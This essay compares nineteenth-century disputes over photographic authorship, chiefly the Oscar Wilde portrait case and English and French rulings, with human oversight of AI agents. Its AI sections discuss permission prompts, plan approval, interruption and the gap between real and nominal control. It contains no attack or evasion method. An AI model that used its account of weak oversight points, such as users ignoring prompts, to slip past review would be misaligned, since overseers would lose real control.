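# Meaningful human control when a machine does most of the work, from photographs to AI agents

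## How a camera divides the work, and what "meaningful human control" means

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it means human involvement that is more than a formality. People now also apply it to other machines, including AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as run commands, edit files or send messages. Someone is nearly always officially in charge of such a system, but it is harder to tell whether that person controls anything, because the machine does most of the work and the person may do little more than start it and take responsibility for the result.

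Photographs raised a similar difficulty. When the first practical processes became public in 1839, it was unclear whether the photographer had made the picture or whether the camera, the chemistry and the sun had. For decades, critics and judges looked for the photographer's contribution in the pose, the lighting, the timing, the choice among negatives and the retouching, and they disagreed about which of these counted. Each of these acts could serve as a test for control, and each has a rough counterpart in what people do with AI agents today.

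### A studio portrait around 1880

The exposure, when light forms the image in the camera, divides the making of a photograph into before, during and after. Around 1880 many studios still used wet plates. Frederick Scott Archer invented the process in 1851, according to *Collodion glass negatives and the attendant photographic process*, from the French national library (BnF). The plate had to stay wet throughout, so the photographer had about fifteen minutes to coat, expose and develop it, according to *Wet Plate Photographic Process*, from Australia's national film and sound archive (NFSA). Factory-made dry plates would soon remove this time limit.

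The photographer began with the arrangement, which is everything settled before the exposure, such as pose, costume, background and lighting. The sitter posed under a skylight, and the photographer drew blinds to soften or direct the light. An iron head-rest behind the sitter helped hold the pose. Estabrooke explained in *Photography in the Studio and in the Field* (1887), a manual for professionals and amateurs, that many people could keep still unaided but very few could hold the position the operator wanted. At this stage the camera supplied only a preview on ground glass, which the photographer used to focus.

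A photographer could greatly change a portrait by arranging the sitter, camera and light differently. In *The Art of Retouching* (1876), the retouchers Burrows and Colton tell a story about a woman with an upturned nose who sits for two photographers. "Mr. Smith" tilts her head up, sets the camera level with it or lower, and lights her from the front and top. In his picture the bridge of her nose is flat and the tip too large. "Mr. Brown" avoids both full face and profile, lights her softly from about forty-five degrees, and delights her with the result. The story does not attribute his success to a better camera.

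Next, an operator prepared the plate by pouring collodion (guncotton dissolved in ether and alcohol, with iodides and bromides added) over clean glass, tilting it until the film was even, and lowering it into a bath of silver nitrate, which made it sensitive to light. The operator chose the recipe, and Estabrooke advised keeping two kinds of collodion and mixing them to suit the effect wanted. But the chemistry also had effects that nobody chose. Freckles came out badly, for instance, though a photographer who knew this could correct for it in advance. Burrows and Colton recommended washing the sitter's face in warm water or rubbing it with a rough towel just beforehand, so that the skin reddened around the freckles and the negative barely showed them.

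The photographer then made the exposure, choosing when to uncover the lens and for how long. While the lens was open, light formed the image and nobody drew or steered anything. Dry plates cut the exposure time to between a tenth and a twentieth of what wet plates had needed at their best. The shutters introduced with them worked by a rubber bulb on a tube, so the operator could stand anywhere in the room, watch the sitter's face and squeeze at the right expression without the sitter knowing. Photographers thus gained finer control over the moment they recorded as exposures became shorter.

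The plate came out of the camera with no visible image. Developer deposited metallic silver where light had struck, and the photographer tilted the dish, watched the picture appear and decided when to stop. A second solution, the fixer, then dissolved the remaining silver salts. The photographer's judgement mattered a good deal during development, but it could not correct every mistake in exposure. An operator could often rescue an overexposed dry plate by changing the developer in time. An underexposed plate was usually not worth the trouble, because later skill could not supply detail that the plate had not recorded, so Estabrooke advised erring towards long exposures.

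Retouching had fewer limits. A retoucher working on the negative with a sharp pencil could turn a fixed stare into an easy smile or give Mr. Smith's client a better nose. Burrows and Colton also complained of retouchers who ruined faultless negatives by smoothing away all character. Estabrooke thought the job belonged to an artist and that photographers should no more do their own retouching than be their own lawyers, so the retoucher was often not the person who had posed the sitter.

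Printing involved selection, which means choosing from what exists, whether a scene to photograph or one picture from many. A single sitting could yield many negatives. *The Lingering Effects of Copyright's Response to the Invention of Photography* (2004), by the legal scholar Christine Haight Farley, records that the portrait of Oscar Wilde that reached the United States Supreme Court in 1884 was one of more than twenty. Sunlight passed through the chosen negative and darkened the sensitive paper underneath. The printer judged the depth, toned the print with gold until the colour was right, and threw out blemished copies. Estabrooke thought this work took as much study and skill as posing and lighting the sitter.

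People therefore made decisions at nearly every step, but not during the exposure itself. Much of the later disagreement arises because those who say the machine made the picture are thinking of the exposure, while those who credit the photographer are thinking of the work done in the hour before and after it.

### Why promoters gave the credit to nature

Photography's inventors emphasized the part of the work done while the lens is open. In a notice to investors in 1838, Louis Daguerre wrote that his process gave nature "the power to reproduce herself", and it was advertised as requiring no knowledge of drawing. In 1839 his English rival, William Henry Fox Talbot, announced a way for natural objects to draw themselves "without the aid of the artist's pencil". The notice for his book of photographs, *The Pencil of Nature*, warned against French engravings that imitated photography but included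 foreground figures the artist had plainly invented. Talbot's own plates were to contain no such additions, and the notice disclaimed any intention of altering them.

This was partly wonder and partly salesmanship. Police forces, asylums and the new social sciences wanted records, and a record loses value once people suspect that its maker chose what it would show. Farley argues that photographers therefore played down their own part and stressed the mechanism. They described the exposure fairly but were misleading about the rest. Alexander Gardner, who photographed the American Civil War, is accused of reaching Gettysburg two days after the fighting, dragging a dead Confederate soldier forty yards, laying a rifle in view and turning the man's head towards the camera. If he did, the photograph is misleading because he arranged the scene, even though the lens recorded it faithfully.

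Courts first dealt with photographs as evidence, and they valued them for the same supposed lack of human involvement. In 1874 Pennsylvania's highest court reasoned that images on a photographic plate and on the retina obeyed the same general laws. In an 1882 Georgia murder case, the victim's throat had been cut, and the nature of the wound came into dispute after he was buried. According to the magazine Cabinet, the judge admitted a photograph, which he thought more accurate than witnesses' memories. He wrote, "We cannot conceive of a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun."

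The status of photographs as evidence remained unsettled for much of the later nineteenth century. American courts now require somebody to authenticate a photograph. Jennifer Mnookin explains in *Photographic Evidence* that a person familiar with the subject must testify that the picture represents it accurately. This witness need not be the photographer, but must be someone lawyers can question.

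### What copyright asks of an author

Copyright is an exclusive right to copy and sell a work, and the US Constitution lets Congress grant it only to "authors" for their "writings". Under American law, the author is the person who created the original expression in a work. "Original" means that the person did not copy it and made at least a little creative choice, so hard work alone is not enough. "Expression" is the particular form the person gave the work, as distinct from the facts or ideas in it. For example, the first person to photograph a famous bridge gains rights only over what is original in that picture, and anyone else may still photograph the bridge.

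Congress added photographs to the copyright statute in 1865. By then portraits were big business, and they were easy to pirate because negatives and paper prints had made copying cheap. Photography had been sold on the idea that nature drew the picture, but a picture drawn by nature had no author and nothing to protect. Photographers who wanted protection now had to argue that their own choices had shaped the picture, which made it less neutral as evidence. Farley observes that the law never forced a decision between these two views and accepted each in its own context.

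### AI agents and the people around them

A chatbot just answers a request, while an AI agent works on it in a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, then repeats these steps until the task is done or it needs a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, uses the example of receipts from a business trip. Claude reads each photographed receipt, extracts the vendor and the amount, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and Claude does not have that figure, it may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, then continue with what it finds there.

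A person can have several roles in this loop. The earliest is setting the task. Besides wording the request, someone chooses which tools the agent may use, which files it can reach, and which standing rules it must follow, such as flagging any expense above a hundred dollars. This is the closest equivalent to a photographer arranging a scene.

In plan approval, a person decides on an agent's proposed approach before the work begins. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, the user can read and edit the plan before letting the agent start. Anthropic reports that users tend to want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. A finer-grained alternative is the permission prompt, in which the agent asks a person to approve one action before taking it. A user might let Claude read a calendar freely but insist on approving every invitation it sends. When a task takes dozens of actions,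 the prompts add up, and Anthropic says users sometimes stop paying attention to them.

A person can also watch the work and interrupt it, though the work is harder to follow when an agent hands parts of it to other agents running in parallel. The person's control also depends on when the agent stops to check in. Anthropic found that users interrupted Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checked in roughly twice as often. The developer's training therefore determines, to a considerable extent, when users exercise their judgement.

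Finally, a person can inspect the result, much as a studio looked over its finished prints. A photographer could throw away a bad plate without consequence, but by the time someone inspects an agent's work, the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file. However, a person can step in at many points during an agent's run, which was almost impossible while a camera's lens was open.

The comparison between copyright and oversight has a more basic limit, because copyright is about who deserves a right in a picture, while oversight is about whether a person can prevent harm. A photographer may have a good claim to a fine picture that came from a lucky accident, but if an agent happens to do no damage, that doesn't mean anyone oversaw it.

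In any of these positions, a person's oversight is real if their judgement can change what the system does, and does change it when it should. It is nominal if they are formally in charge but the outcome would be the same without their judgement. An onlooker may see no difference, since in both cases somebody reads a screen and clicks "approve".

### From weapons to a general theory

In 2013, the campaign group Article 36 brought the term "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Under this principle, humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars took it up. The word "meaningful" matters because a human can easily be part of the process without controlling anything, for example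 if their whole job is to push a button by reflex whenever a light goes on.

People disagreed about what would count as meaningful. Some scholars insisted that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Another proposal was that commanders keep enough control if they plan properly and follow established targeting procedures before deploying the weapon, even if nobody intervenes afterwards. The disagreement closely resembles the choice between permission prompts and plan approval.

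In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a theory meant to cover both weapons and civilian machines. Against both camps, they argued that control does not require a person to be close to the event in time or space, and that following a procedure is not enough if the commander misunderstands the machine. They started from a philosophical account of responsibility in which people answer for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derived two necessary conditions for control.

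The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. Their example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new pictures without a mistake. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures and none of the husky pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow "wolf". A system can therefore have a perfect record and still fail completely at tracking, and so can a human reviewer who approves everything while the agent happens to be right.

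A photographic plate meets the factual half of this condition well. If the wound had been different, the picture would have been too, and the Georgia judge relied on that. The plate does not respond to the photographer's reasons, which affect the picture only through what people do before and after the exposure.

Tracking does not specify whose reasons count. They may be a legislator's or a designer's. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules even when its passenger would prefer that it didn't. Tracking also does not guarantee good conduct. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because she wants an unlawful attack, has control of it and is guilty for that reason.

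The second condition, tracing, is that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who designs or uses it and who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for it. The standard example is a drunk driver. He is too drunk to control the car properly when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to his earlier decision to drink when he knew he would drive.

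When several people are involved, the trail can fail even if nobody means any harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that responsibility for its use lies with the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. No single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, and a signature from either group would not change that.

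## The Oscar Wilde portrait and the absent studio owners

In the early 1880s, a court in Washington had to decide who, if anyone, was the author of a studio portrait of Oscar Wilde, and a court in London had to decide the same about a photograph of a team of Australian cricketers. In both cases an employee had worked the camera and his employer claimed to be the author. The employer won in Washington and lost in London. The American judges took much of their reasoning from the English decision, and lawyers still rely on the American one, including in disputes over images made with AI.

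### The portrait and the trade cards

Wilde came to New York at the start of 1882 for a lecture tour. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, the tour was meant to publicise *Patience*, a Gilbert and Sullivan comic opera that made fun of him. On 5 January he sat for Napoleon Sarony, the most famous portrait photographer in America. Sarony, who specialised in actors, had trained as a lithographer and studied painting in Paris before he took up photography. His studio filled a building on Union Square, and Farley lists an Egyptian mummy, a suit of armour and a crocodile among the props. He cajoled his sitters, and sometimes parodied or intimidated them, to get a dramatic expression.

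In the portrait "Oscar Wilde No. 18", Wilde sits on a settee strewn with fur and tapestries. He wears a velvet suit with knee breeches and silk stockings. One foot rests on a carpet that somebody has bunched up to support it. He leans forward with his elbow on his knee and his head on his hand, and holds a small book in the other hand.

In his complaint to the court, quoted in *The Author Was Not an Author* (Subotnik, 2016), Sarony said he had a contract with Wilde and had paid him for the sole right to make and sell portraits of him in the United States. That right was worth little if anyone could copy the prints.

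The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company copied No. 18 onto cards that shops used as advertisements. According to *Wilde as the Subject of a Groundbreaking Copyright Infringement Case* (Oscar Wilde in America), the company had made 30,000 cards for a New York department store and was about to deliver another 100,000 to one in Chicago. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884) gives the number of copies sold or put on sale as 85,000. The company had to pay Sarony $600 for these copies and the plates, and another $10 for the copies it still held.

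The company did not dispute the number of copies. It argued that the notice on the prints, "Copyright, 1882, by N. Sarony", should have given his first name in full, but neither court took this seriously. It also argued that Congress had no power to protect photographs at all, because a photographer is not an author and a photograph is not a writing.

The case went first to the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York, as *Sarony v. Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co.* (1883). Judge Coxe thought that a trial court should strike down an act of Congress only if it was convinced beyond a reasonable doubt that it was unconstitutional. He found the question doubtful, so he let the act stand. Sarony won in that court without any ruling that photographers were authors.

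### The case against the photographer

At the Supreme Court, the company's lawyers argued that the intelligence photography required had come from its inventors. Somebody had discovered the effect of light on a prepared plate, others had devised the chemicals, lenses and machinery, and all of them could take out patents. The photographer then had only to operate the equipment and transfer an existing object onto a plate. A painter or engraver puts an idea into a picture, but the lawyers held that a photograph's highest merit was its accuracy, so it was better the less the photographer put into it.

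The company's lawyers also made a more commercial argument in their brief, which Subotnik quotes. They argued that nobody would have bought the picture if Sarony had put an unknown labourer in the same position with the same accessories, so its merit came from Wilde's face and fame. This is a poor argument about authorship, because a biography of a famous person also sells better than one of an unknown labourer, and the biographer is still its author. But it allowed the company to deny Sarony the credit without giving it to anyone else. The lawyers also suggested that the sun was the picture's author, if it had one.

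A better version of the objection came from France. The editors who published Judge Coxe's decision printed after it a translation of a French debate on the same question. In it, a government lawyer called Thomas had told a Paris court that a painter's intelligence guides the brush throughout, correcting and improving the first idea up to the last moment. A photographer, he argued, does all the thinking beforehand, and after setting up the apparatus "remains a complete stranger to what is taking place". If the photographer then left the room, the light would still finish the picture.

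Thomas could accept everything Sarony later said about posing and lighting, but he thought it came too early to count. The French treatise writer Eugène Pouillet replied that the camera takes over only the manual part of the work, while the photographer still conceives the picture, arranges the accessories and the light, and sets the camera's distance to get the desired size and sharpness. Thomas and Pouillet agreed about what happens in a studio but disagreed about whether a person controls a result by setting the conditions for a process they cannot correct once it starts.

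### What the Supreme Court decided

Justice Samuel Miller, who wrote the opinion, admitted that the constitutional question was "not free from difficulty". He took "author" to mean the person to whom something owes its origin, and "writings" to include every form in which an author gives visible expression to the ideas in his mind. The first Congress had protected maps and charts as well as books in 1790, and a later Congress added engravings in 1802. Many members of those early Congresses had helped to frame the Constitution, so they presumably knew what it allowed. Miller thought the early lists probably left out photographs because they did not yet exist.

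Congress could therefore protect photographs, but only so far as they represented the author's "original intellectual conceptions". The Court still had to decide whether Sarony's picture did.

Miller wrote that the lithographers' account of photography might be true of "the ordinary production of a photograph", and that in such a case copyright might give no protection, but he added, "On the question as thus stated we decide nothing." He did not explain what made a photograph ordinary. A view of a street might be ordinary, and so might a portrait from a cheap studio. Farley mentions an operator who boasted of taking ninety-seven negatives in eight hours, and says that few photographers had more than two sets for posing. In a studio like that, one sitter after another posed in the same place. Farley thinks the Court could have avoided the problem by holding that choosing a scene to photograph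 was enough for copyright. Because it didn't, later judges had to stretch Sarony's case to fit photographs that nobody had posed.

Miller also explained why anyone who sues for copyright infringement should have to prove originality. An inventor had to satisfy the Commissioner of Patents that the invention was new and useful before getting a patent, and an opponent could still challenge it in court afterwards. A copyright claimant only had to deposit two copies with the Librarian of Congress, along with a name and a title, and nobody examined the claim. A lawsuit might be the first time anyone asked whether the named author had contributed anything. Miller therefore thought proof of "intellectual production, of thought, and conception" was even more important in copyright than in patents.

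Miller quoted the trial court's third finding of fact as Sarony's proof. It stated that Sarony had made the picture "entirely from his own original mental conception". According to the finding, he gave this conception visible form by posing Wilde in front of the camera, selecting and arranging the costume, draperies and other accessories, arranging Wilde to present graceful outlines, arranging the light and shade, and suggesting and evoking the desired expression. He produced the picture from this arrangement, which was "made entirely by the plaintiff". Miller concluded that the portrait was an original work of art and that Sarony was its author.

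### The cricketers and the three judges

Miller discussed only one earlier case about the authorship of photographs, *Nottage v. Jackson*, which the English Court of Appeal had decided in August 1883. The plaintiffs, who traded as the London Stereoscopic Company, had arranged with the captain of the touring Australian cricketers to photograph the team, and sent a man to do it. The New Zealand Herald's *Important Question of Copy Right* (1883) places him at the Oval, the London cricket ground, while Miller thought he had gone to a country town. Either way, the owners stayed away. They registered themselves as the picture's authors and sued a photographer named Jackson for pirating it.

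English law required the owners to register the name of the author. At the trial, Mr Justice Field held that the author was the man who had taken the negative, so the registration was wrong and the claim failed. The three appeal judges agreed that the owners had to lose, but each described authorship differently.

One of the owners could have done more without leaving London. He could have given his employee a seating plan, with the captain in the middle and the tallest men behind, and told him where to put the camera and to wait until the sun was off the players' faces.

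Brett, the senior judge, said he could only come near to a definition. He thought the author was the person who comes closest to being the cause of the picture. He took this "effective cause" to be whoever supervises the arrangement, puts the people in position and decides where they are to be. An owner with a seating plan has decided where everybody is to be. However, Brett also required the author to have "actually formed the picture", and an owner who had only sent a letter could not move a cricketer who sat in the wrong place. Brett might have favoured the owner if the employee only read out the names, but the owner's claim would be much weaker if the employee had to rearrange the group on the spot.

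Lord Justice Cotton's test is the most favourable to the absent owner. He defined authorship as originating, making and producing a work as "the inventive or master mind", which hardly describes an employee following someone else's plan. But Cotton also said that suggesting the idea or supplying materials and instruments was not enough, and he wanted the author to be the originator in the making of the picture. The owner's plan would therefore have to govern how the employee made the photograph, not just give him a starting point.

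In a passage quoted in Ginsburg and Budiardjo's *Authors and Machines* (2019), Lord Justice Bowen said the author is the man who "gives effect to the idea, fancy, or imagination". He excluded the man who pays, the man who contributes the machinery, the man who finances the expedition or sends it out, and anyone who forms the idea but does nothing towards embodying it. A detailed plan might count as a first step towards embodying the idea, so these exclusions would not necessarily rule out the owner. But the employee at the ground does far more to give effect to the idea, and Bowen seems the least likely of the three judges to have found for the man in London.

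The judges never had to answer this question, because the real owners had given no such instructions. Scholars differ on how to read the case. Farley reads British law as making the camera operator the author unless the owner was present and giving input, so instructions from afar would not be enough. Ginsburg and Budiardjo put more weight on how detailed the instructions are. They define authorship as forming a detailed creative plan and controlling its execution. In their view, an assistant who stays within the plan is an amanuensis, like a secretary taking dictation, and the result belongs to the person who made the plan.

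They illustrate this with *The Little Prince*, in which a boy orders a stranded airman to draw him a sheep. The order alone does not make the boy an author. If he had specified the colour and curl of the fleece, the roundness of the body and how far the eyes and mouth were open, he might have shared authorship with the airman. He would be the sole author only if the airman made no expressive choices, which is unlikely when somebody draws by hand. An operator with a fixed camera and a fixed group has fewer such choices, so an absent studio owner could come closer to sole authorship of a photograph than of a drawing.

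Ginsburg and Budiardjo also cite a 1999 case about a documentary on the wreck of the *Titanic*. The defendants objected that the director had never dived to the ship and so had not filmed it himself. The court accepted his claim to authorship because he had exercised a high degree of control over the filming. This suggests that modern American law does not require an author to be present. But a plan made at a distance covers only what its maker foresaw. If the captain arrives late or a cloud covers the sun, the employee either asks what to do or decides for himself, and each decision he makes himself weakens the owner's claim.

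The English judges' reasoning also makes "effective cause" narrower than "cause", since it covers the person whose direction shaped the picture but not people who merely made it possible. The owners therefore could not rely on the fact that there would have been no photograph without them. They had arranged it with the captain and sent the man, but they had not affected how it looked. If a rival firm had sent the same employee to the same ground, he might well have taken an identical picture.

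Studio owners had reason to worry about this. A few days after newspapers reported the decision, an MP named Macfarlane raised it in the House of Commons. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he warned that it would permit "wholesale piracy of valuable property". He said owners could no longer employ paid operators without forfeiting their copyright, and asked whether the copyright in every photograph already taken was now invalid. The Attorney General had seen only a newspaper report and had no view. Macfarlane was concerned with who ought to own a picture, a fair question for a business that pays for the plates and the wages, but the owners had lost because they had stated on a form that they were the authors.

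### The people who were not on Sarony's list

Like the London owners, Sarony owned a studio and employed the man who worked the camera. He won where they lost because he was in the room arranging the picture, which made him the effective cause in Brett's sense. For Mr Justice Field, the author was whoever took the negative, so if the Court had followed him, the author of the Wilde portrait would have been Sarony's camera operator. The English courts did not need to choose between these rules, because the man at the cricket ground was the author under both.

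Benjamin Richardson operated the camera. Farley notes that modern readers often assume Sarony took the photograph himself, although he had little interest in camera work and regularly left it to Richardson. She suggests that Richardson may have had the better claim to be its author. Someone had to choose the angle, distance, framing, focus and moment of exposure. She finds no evidence that Sarony directed these choices, and he did not mention them when he listed what he had done.

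The argument is reasonable about framing and distance, though a lack of recorded directions does not prove that Sarony gave none. It is less convincing about timing. Farley suggests that Wilde's expression may owe something to Richardson's choice of moment, but she also says that exposures could last up to a minute and that Sarony used a mechanical device to keep sitters in position. When a sitter has to hold an expression that long, the operator's choice of moment matters little.

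The lighting is a more direct problem for the Court's finding that Sarony made the arrangement, including the light and shade, "entirely" by himself. Oscar Wilde in America, an archive run by the researcher John Cooper, credits Sarony with the scene and the mood, but describes Richardson as helping with the lighting and looking after the camera. If Richardson regularly helped with the lights, "entirely" is probably wrong, even if Sarony had the final say.

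Wilde's contribution is harder to measure. The finding credited Sarony with selecting the costume, but according to the Metropolitan Museum, Wilde arrived at the studio wearing the clothes he was going to lecture in. Sarony could have accepted them, adjusted them or asked for something else, but the velvet breeches were not his idea. Farley adds that resting his head on his hand was a trademark of Wilde's, and she doubts that a man who built his public image so carefully would have submitted to a photographer's whims. She has the same doubt about Sarony's portraits of Sarah Bernhardt, an actress who hardly needed a photographer to teach her expressions.

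People noticed this at the time. On 14 December 1883, the day after the parties submitted the case to the Supreme Court, the New York Times ran a piece titled "Did Sarony Invent Oscar Wilde?" Ginsburg (2020) reprints it among the documents of the case in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony (US 1884)*.

Subotnik points out that Wilde may have originated the look without being an author of the photograph. A photographer can compose a picture from things other people made. Sarony presumably didn't make the settee or the carpet, and nobody thinks the carpet-maker was a co-author. But Wilde, unlike the furnishings, could propose a pose of his own or improve on one of Sarony's. The wording of the finding allows for this in a way, since a photographer who suggests and evokes an expression still depends on the sitter to produce it.

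### Nothing after the pose

Farley mainly criticizes the Court for finding authorship only in acts that took place before the exposure. The Court gave no credit for releasing the shutter, choosing among the negatives or changing the picture afterwards.

Sarony certainly chose among his pictures. Farley counts twenty-seven photographs of Wilde from the sitting, of which Sarony registered only eleven with the Copyright Office. Oscar Wilde in America's later *Introducing The Sarony Photographs* lists twenty-nine from 1882, including four from a second visit that year, which would leave twenty-five from the January sitting. These are only the surviving pictures, and the studio may have thrown away other plates. Cooper (2020), in *Oscar Wilde, 1882*, describes one photograph that Sarony probably never put on sale. It may survive in only one print, although an illustrator for a weekly newspaper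 worked from it within three weeks of the sitting.

It's unclear how much credit this selection deserves, because Sarony may have registered the pictures he thought best or those he expected others to pirate. But choosing No. 18 from a couple of dozen similar portraits decided what the public saw, and he could choose with the finished pictures in front of him, whereas when he posed Wilde he had to guess how the plate would come out.

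Sarony was also a skilled retoucher. Farley thinks that retouching was vital to his success, because his celebrity sitters were vain, and that it was the part of photography most like a traditional artist's handiwork. Sarony still left it off his list, probably because he, like some other photographers, regarded it as cheating. This suggests that he chose what to tell the Court with some care for his reputation, though it doesn't show that he retouched No. 18.

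Farley explains the Court's choice as a way to protect the standing of photographs as impartial evidence. If judges had found authorship in the timing or the retouching, they would have admitted that every photograph involves choices, including the photographs lawyers show to juries. Because the Court found authorship only in what was in front of the camera, people could go on thinking of the camera itself as neutral.

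Farley is right about the effect, but it is less clear that the Court intended it. Miller's opinion doesn't mention photographs as evidence. He may have stopped at the pose because Sarony's list stopped there. Farley observes that the wording of the finding also appears in Sarony's brief, and that the art photographers of the day talked in the same way. They stressed composition because it made them look like painters and set them apart from the cheap studios. She also concedes that the Court might have located authorship elsewhere if it had considered another photographer's work.

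The obvious reply to much of this criticism is that nobody had asked the Court about Richardson or Wilde. Farley acknowledges this in a footnote. Sarony owned the establishment, and no one in the case claimed that anyone else was the author. Ginsburg and Budiardjo describe Richardson as effectively an amanuensis and observe that neither court considered whether he had contributed anything creative.

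Subotnik explains why neither side would have raised the possibility that Wilde, the sitter, or Richardson, the assistant, was an author. Sarony had no reason to share the credit. Proving that Wilde or Richardson was the author would only have meant that the lithographers should have asked him for permission instead of Sarony. Their defence worked only if the picture had no human author.

This means the judges didn't ignore an argument that somebody had put to them, but it also means we can learn little from Sarony's victory about how he, Richardson and Wilde divided the work. The Court had compared Sarony only with the camera and the sun, not with the other two men.

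### Proof by description

Miller had insisted that an author who sues must prove originality, but he then accepted a description that nobody had tested. The two sides had agreed to do without a jury and to limit the defences, and they argued only questions of law before Judge Coxe. Nobody had occasion to ask Richardson who had moved the lights, or Wilde who had thought of resting his head on his hand.

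Farley points out that the judges assessed how Sarony worked and did not look for signs of an author in the picture. They called it "harmonious" and "graceful" but never explained how its harmony revealed who had made it. That would have been difficult to tell from the print. Two of the surviving photographs of Wilde, both numbered 9, are nearly identical, except that he holds a book of his poems in only one. Somebody decided on the change between the two exposures, but the pictures don't show whether it was Sarony, Richardson or Wilde.

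The judges also did not ask what would have happened if Sarony had stayed at home that day. Wilde would still have arrived in velvet, and Richardson could still have lit and photographed him. The fur and the bunched-up carpet might not have been in the picture, but Wilde would very possibly still have posed with his head on his hand. The Court did not need this comparison because copyright required only that some original conception in the picture came from Sarony, and it would be surprising if none did. But we need the comparison to tell whether a person's oversight is real or nominal.

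A New York court came closer to making one in 1893, in a case Subotnik describes. Benjamin Falk had photographed the actress Julia Marlowe in one of her stage roles, and this time the defendants did credit the sitter. They called Falk a "mere mechanic" and thought it absurd that he could have suggested a pose or an expression to a trained actress. The judge admitted it was impossible to say how much of the artistry was hers.

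The judge decided for Falk partly because Falk could see how the light and shadow fell on Marlowe's face and figure, while Marlowe, standing side-on to the camera, could not have judged how far to turn so that they fell well. This attributes the choice to the person who had the information needed to make it. The judge also had a competing photograph of Marlowe, in the same dress and from the same side. In that one, he thought, she was just a pretty woman standing for her picture, whereas in Falk's she had disappeared into the character. Marlowe may simply have acted better on the day she sat for Falk, and the verdict depended on the judge's taste, but he had at least compared Falk's photograph with one that Falk had not posed.

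## Critics who denied that photographers control their pictures

The lithographers who copied Wilde's portrait told the Supreme Court that a photographer only operates equipment. French writers had been making the same objection since the 1850s, and a distinguished photographer was later among those who made it most forcefully. Some critics thought photographers had no ideas to express. Others made the harder charge to answer, that photographers had ideas but could not reliably express them in the picture.

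### Baudelaire, the Paris courts and the painters' petition

In 1859 French photographers won permission to exhibit in the same building as the Salon, the official exhibition of painting and sculpture, though in a separate area. The poet Charles Baudelaire reviewed the Salon and was furious. In the passage Farley quotes, he complains that the public took art to mean exact copying, saw that cameras copied exactly, and concluded that photography and art were the same thing. Baudelaire rejected the idea that art meant exact copying. He thought the value of imaginative work depended on something a person adds from the soul. He accepted photography as "secretary and clerk" to anyone who needed exact facts.

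Baudelaire was writing about imagination, and he said little about how anyone makes a photograph. Farley reports a suggestion that he had not looked at the photographs on show and that his real target was the commercial trade. The poet and politician Alphonse de Lamartine addressed control more directly. He asked where the choice was in catching a sunbeam on glass, and answered that it might be in the crystal but was certainly not in man. Melara reports in *Photography and Other Menaces to Nineteenth-Century French Literary and Artistic Traditions* that, after seeing the work of the portraitist Adam-Salomon, Lamartine called photography a solar phenomenon in which the artist "collaborates with the sun". His first view had come from a general idea of the apparatus, and he gave it up after seeing what one person did with it. A career of fine portraits is harder to attribute to luck than a single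 one.

In 1861 the Paris portraitists Mayer and Pierson sued three competitors, Betbeder, Thiébault and Schwabbé, for copying and selling their portraits of the statesmen Cavour and Palmerston. The French copyright law dated from 1793, long before photography, and covered productions of the mind or of genius that belonged to the fine arts. So while Sarony had to show only that he was an author, Mayer and Pierson had to show that a photograph could be art. Their lawyer built his whole speech on that question, according to the Luxembourg magazine forum.lu (2011).

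They lost at first. The historian Rosson, in *What Is AI Doing To Art?*, says the lower court saw photography as little more than a chemical process for fixing the image of objects with a machine. On 10 April 1862 the Paris appeal court reversed the decision. According to the French rulings translated in the Federal Reporter, the American law reports that printed Judge Coxe's decision, the court held that photographs were not always art but could be, "within limits and to a certain degree". In a landscape, the photographer's taste and intelligence could appear in the viewpoint and the effects of light and shade. In a portrait, they could also appear in the pose, costume and accessories. These choices gave the work the stamp of the photographer's personality.

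The list closely resembles the one Sarony gave twenty years later but adds viewpoint, and everything on it happens before the exposure. Rosson, however, writes that Mayer and Pierson called their pictures photographic drawings and so established that darkroom development was part of the creative process. They may well have argued this, but development is not among the grounds in the *Federal Reporter*, and the appeal court could reach its result without it.

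On 28 November 1862 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, refused to lay down a rule. Because the law did not define what made something a production of the mind, trial judges had to decide each case on its facts. They promptly disagreed:

| Date | Case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 1863 | Mayer and Pierson again | Protected. However much the light and chemicals do, the operator decides the aspect under which the subject meets the light. |
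| December 1863 | Disdéri | Not protected. The operator may show taste in the arrangement and pose, but the process is mechanical. |
| March 1864 | Masson, lower court | Not protected. The operator's talent may help the result, but "genius" cannot affect what the light does. |
| April 1864 | Duroni and Muller | Protected, because a draughtsman had substantially altered the negative. |
| May 1864 | Masson, Paris appeal court | Protected, because of the pose, clothing and accessories. |

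The judges in the Disdéri case and the appeal judges hardly differed about the facts, and both accepted that photographers show taste in posing a sitter. The Disdéri judges agreed with the government lawyer Thomas that this taste came too early to count, while the appeal judges thought it counted if it showed in the result. The Duroni ruling avoided the disagreement because a draughtsman working on a negative directs the execution by hand, which Thomas said a photographer could not do.

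Thomas and his opponent Pouillet both disliked deciding case by case whether a photograph deserved protection. Pouillet complained that this made judges rule on which pictures were artistic enough, and he wanted to protect all photographs. He argued that if a painter could put a finished conception on canvas in one stroke, the picture would still be the painter's own. But Pouillet was assuming what Thomas denied, because the painter's stroke transfers only what he has conceived, while an exposure also records whatever happens to be in front of the lens. Pouillet's better argument was that two photographers of the same model will produce distinguishable pictures. This proves that it matters who takes the photograph, but not that the photographers intended the difference.

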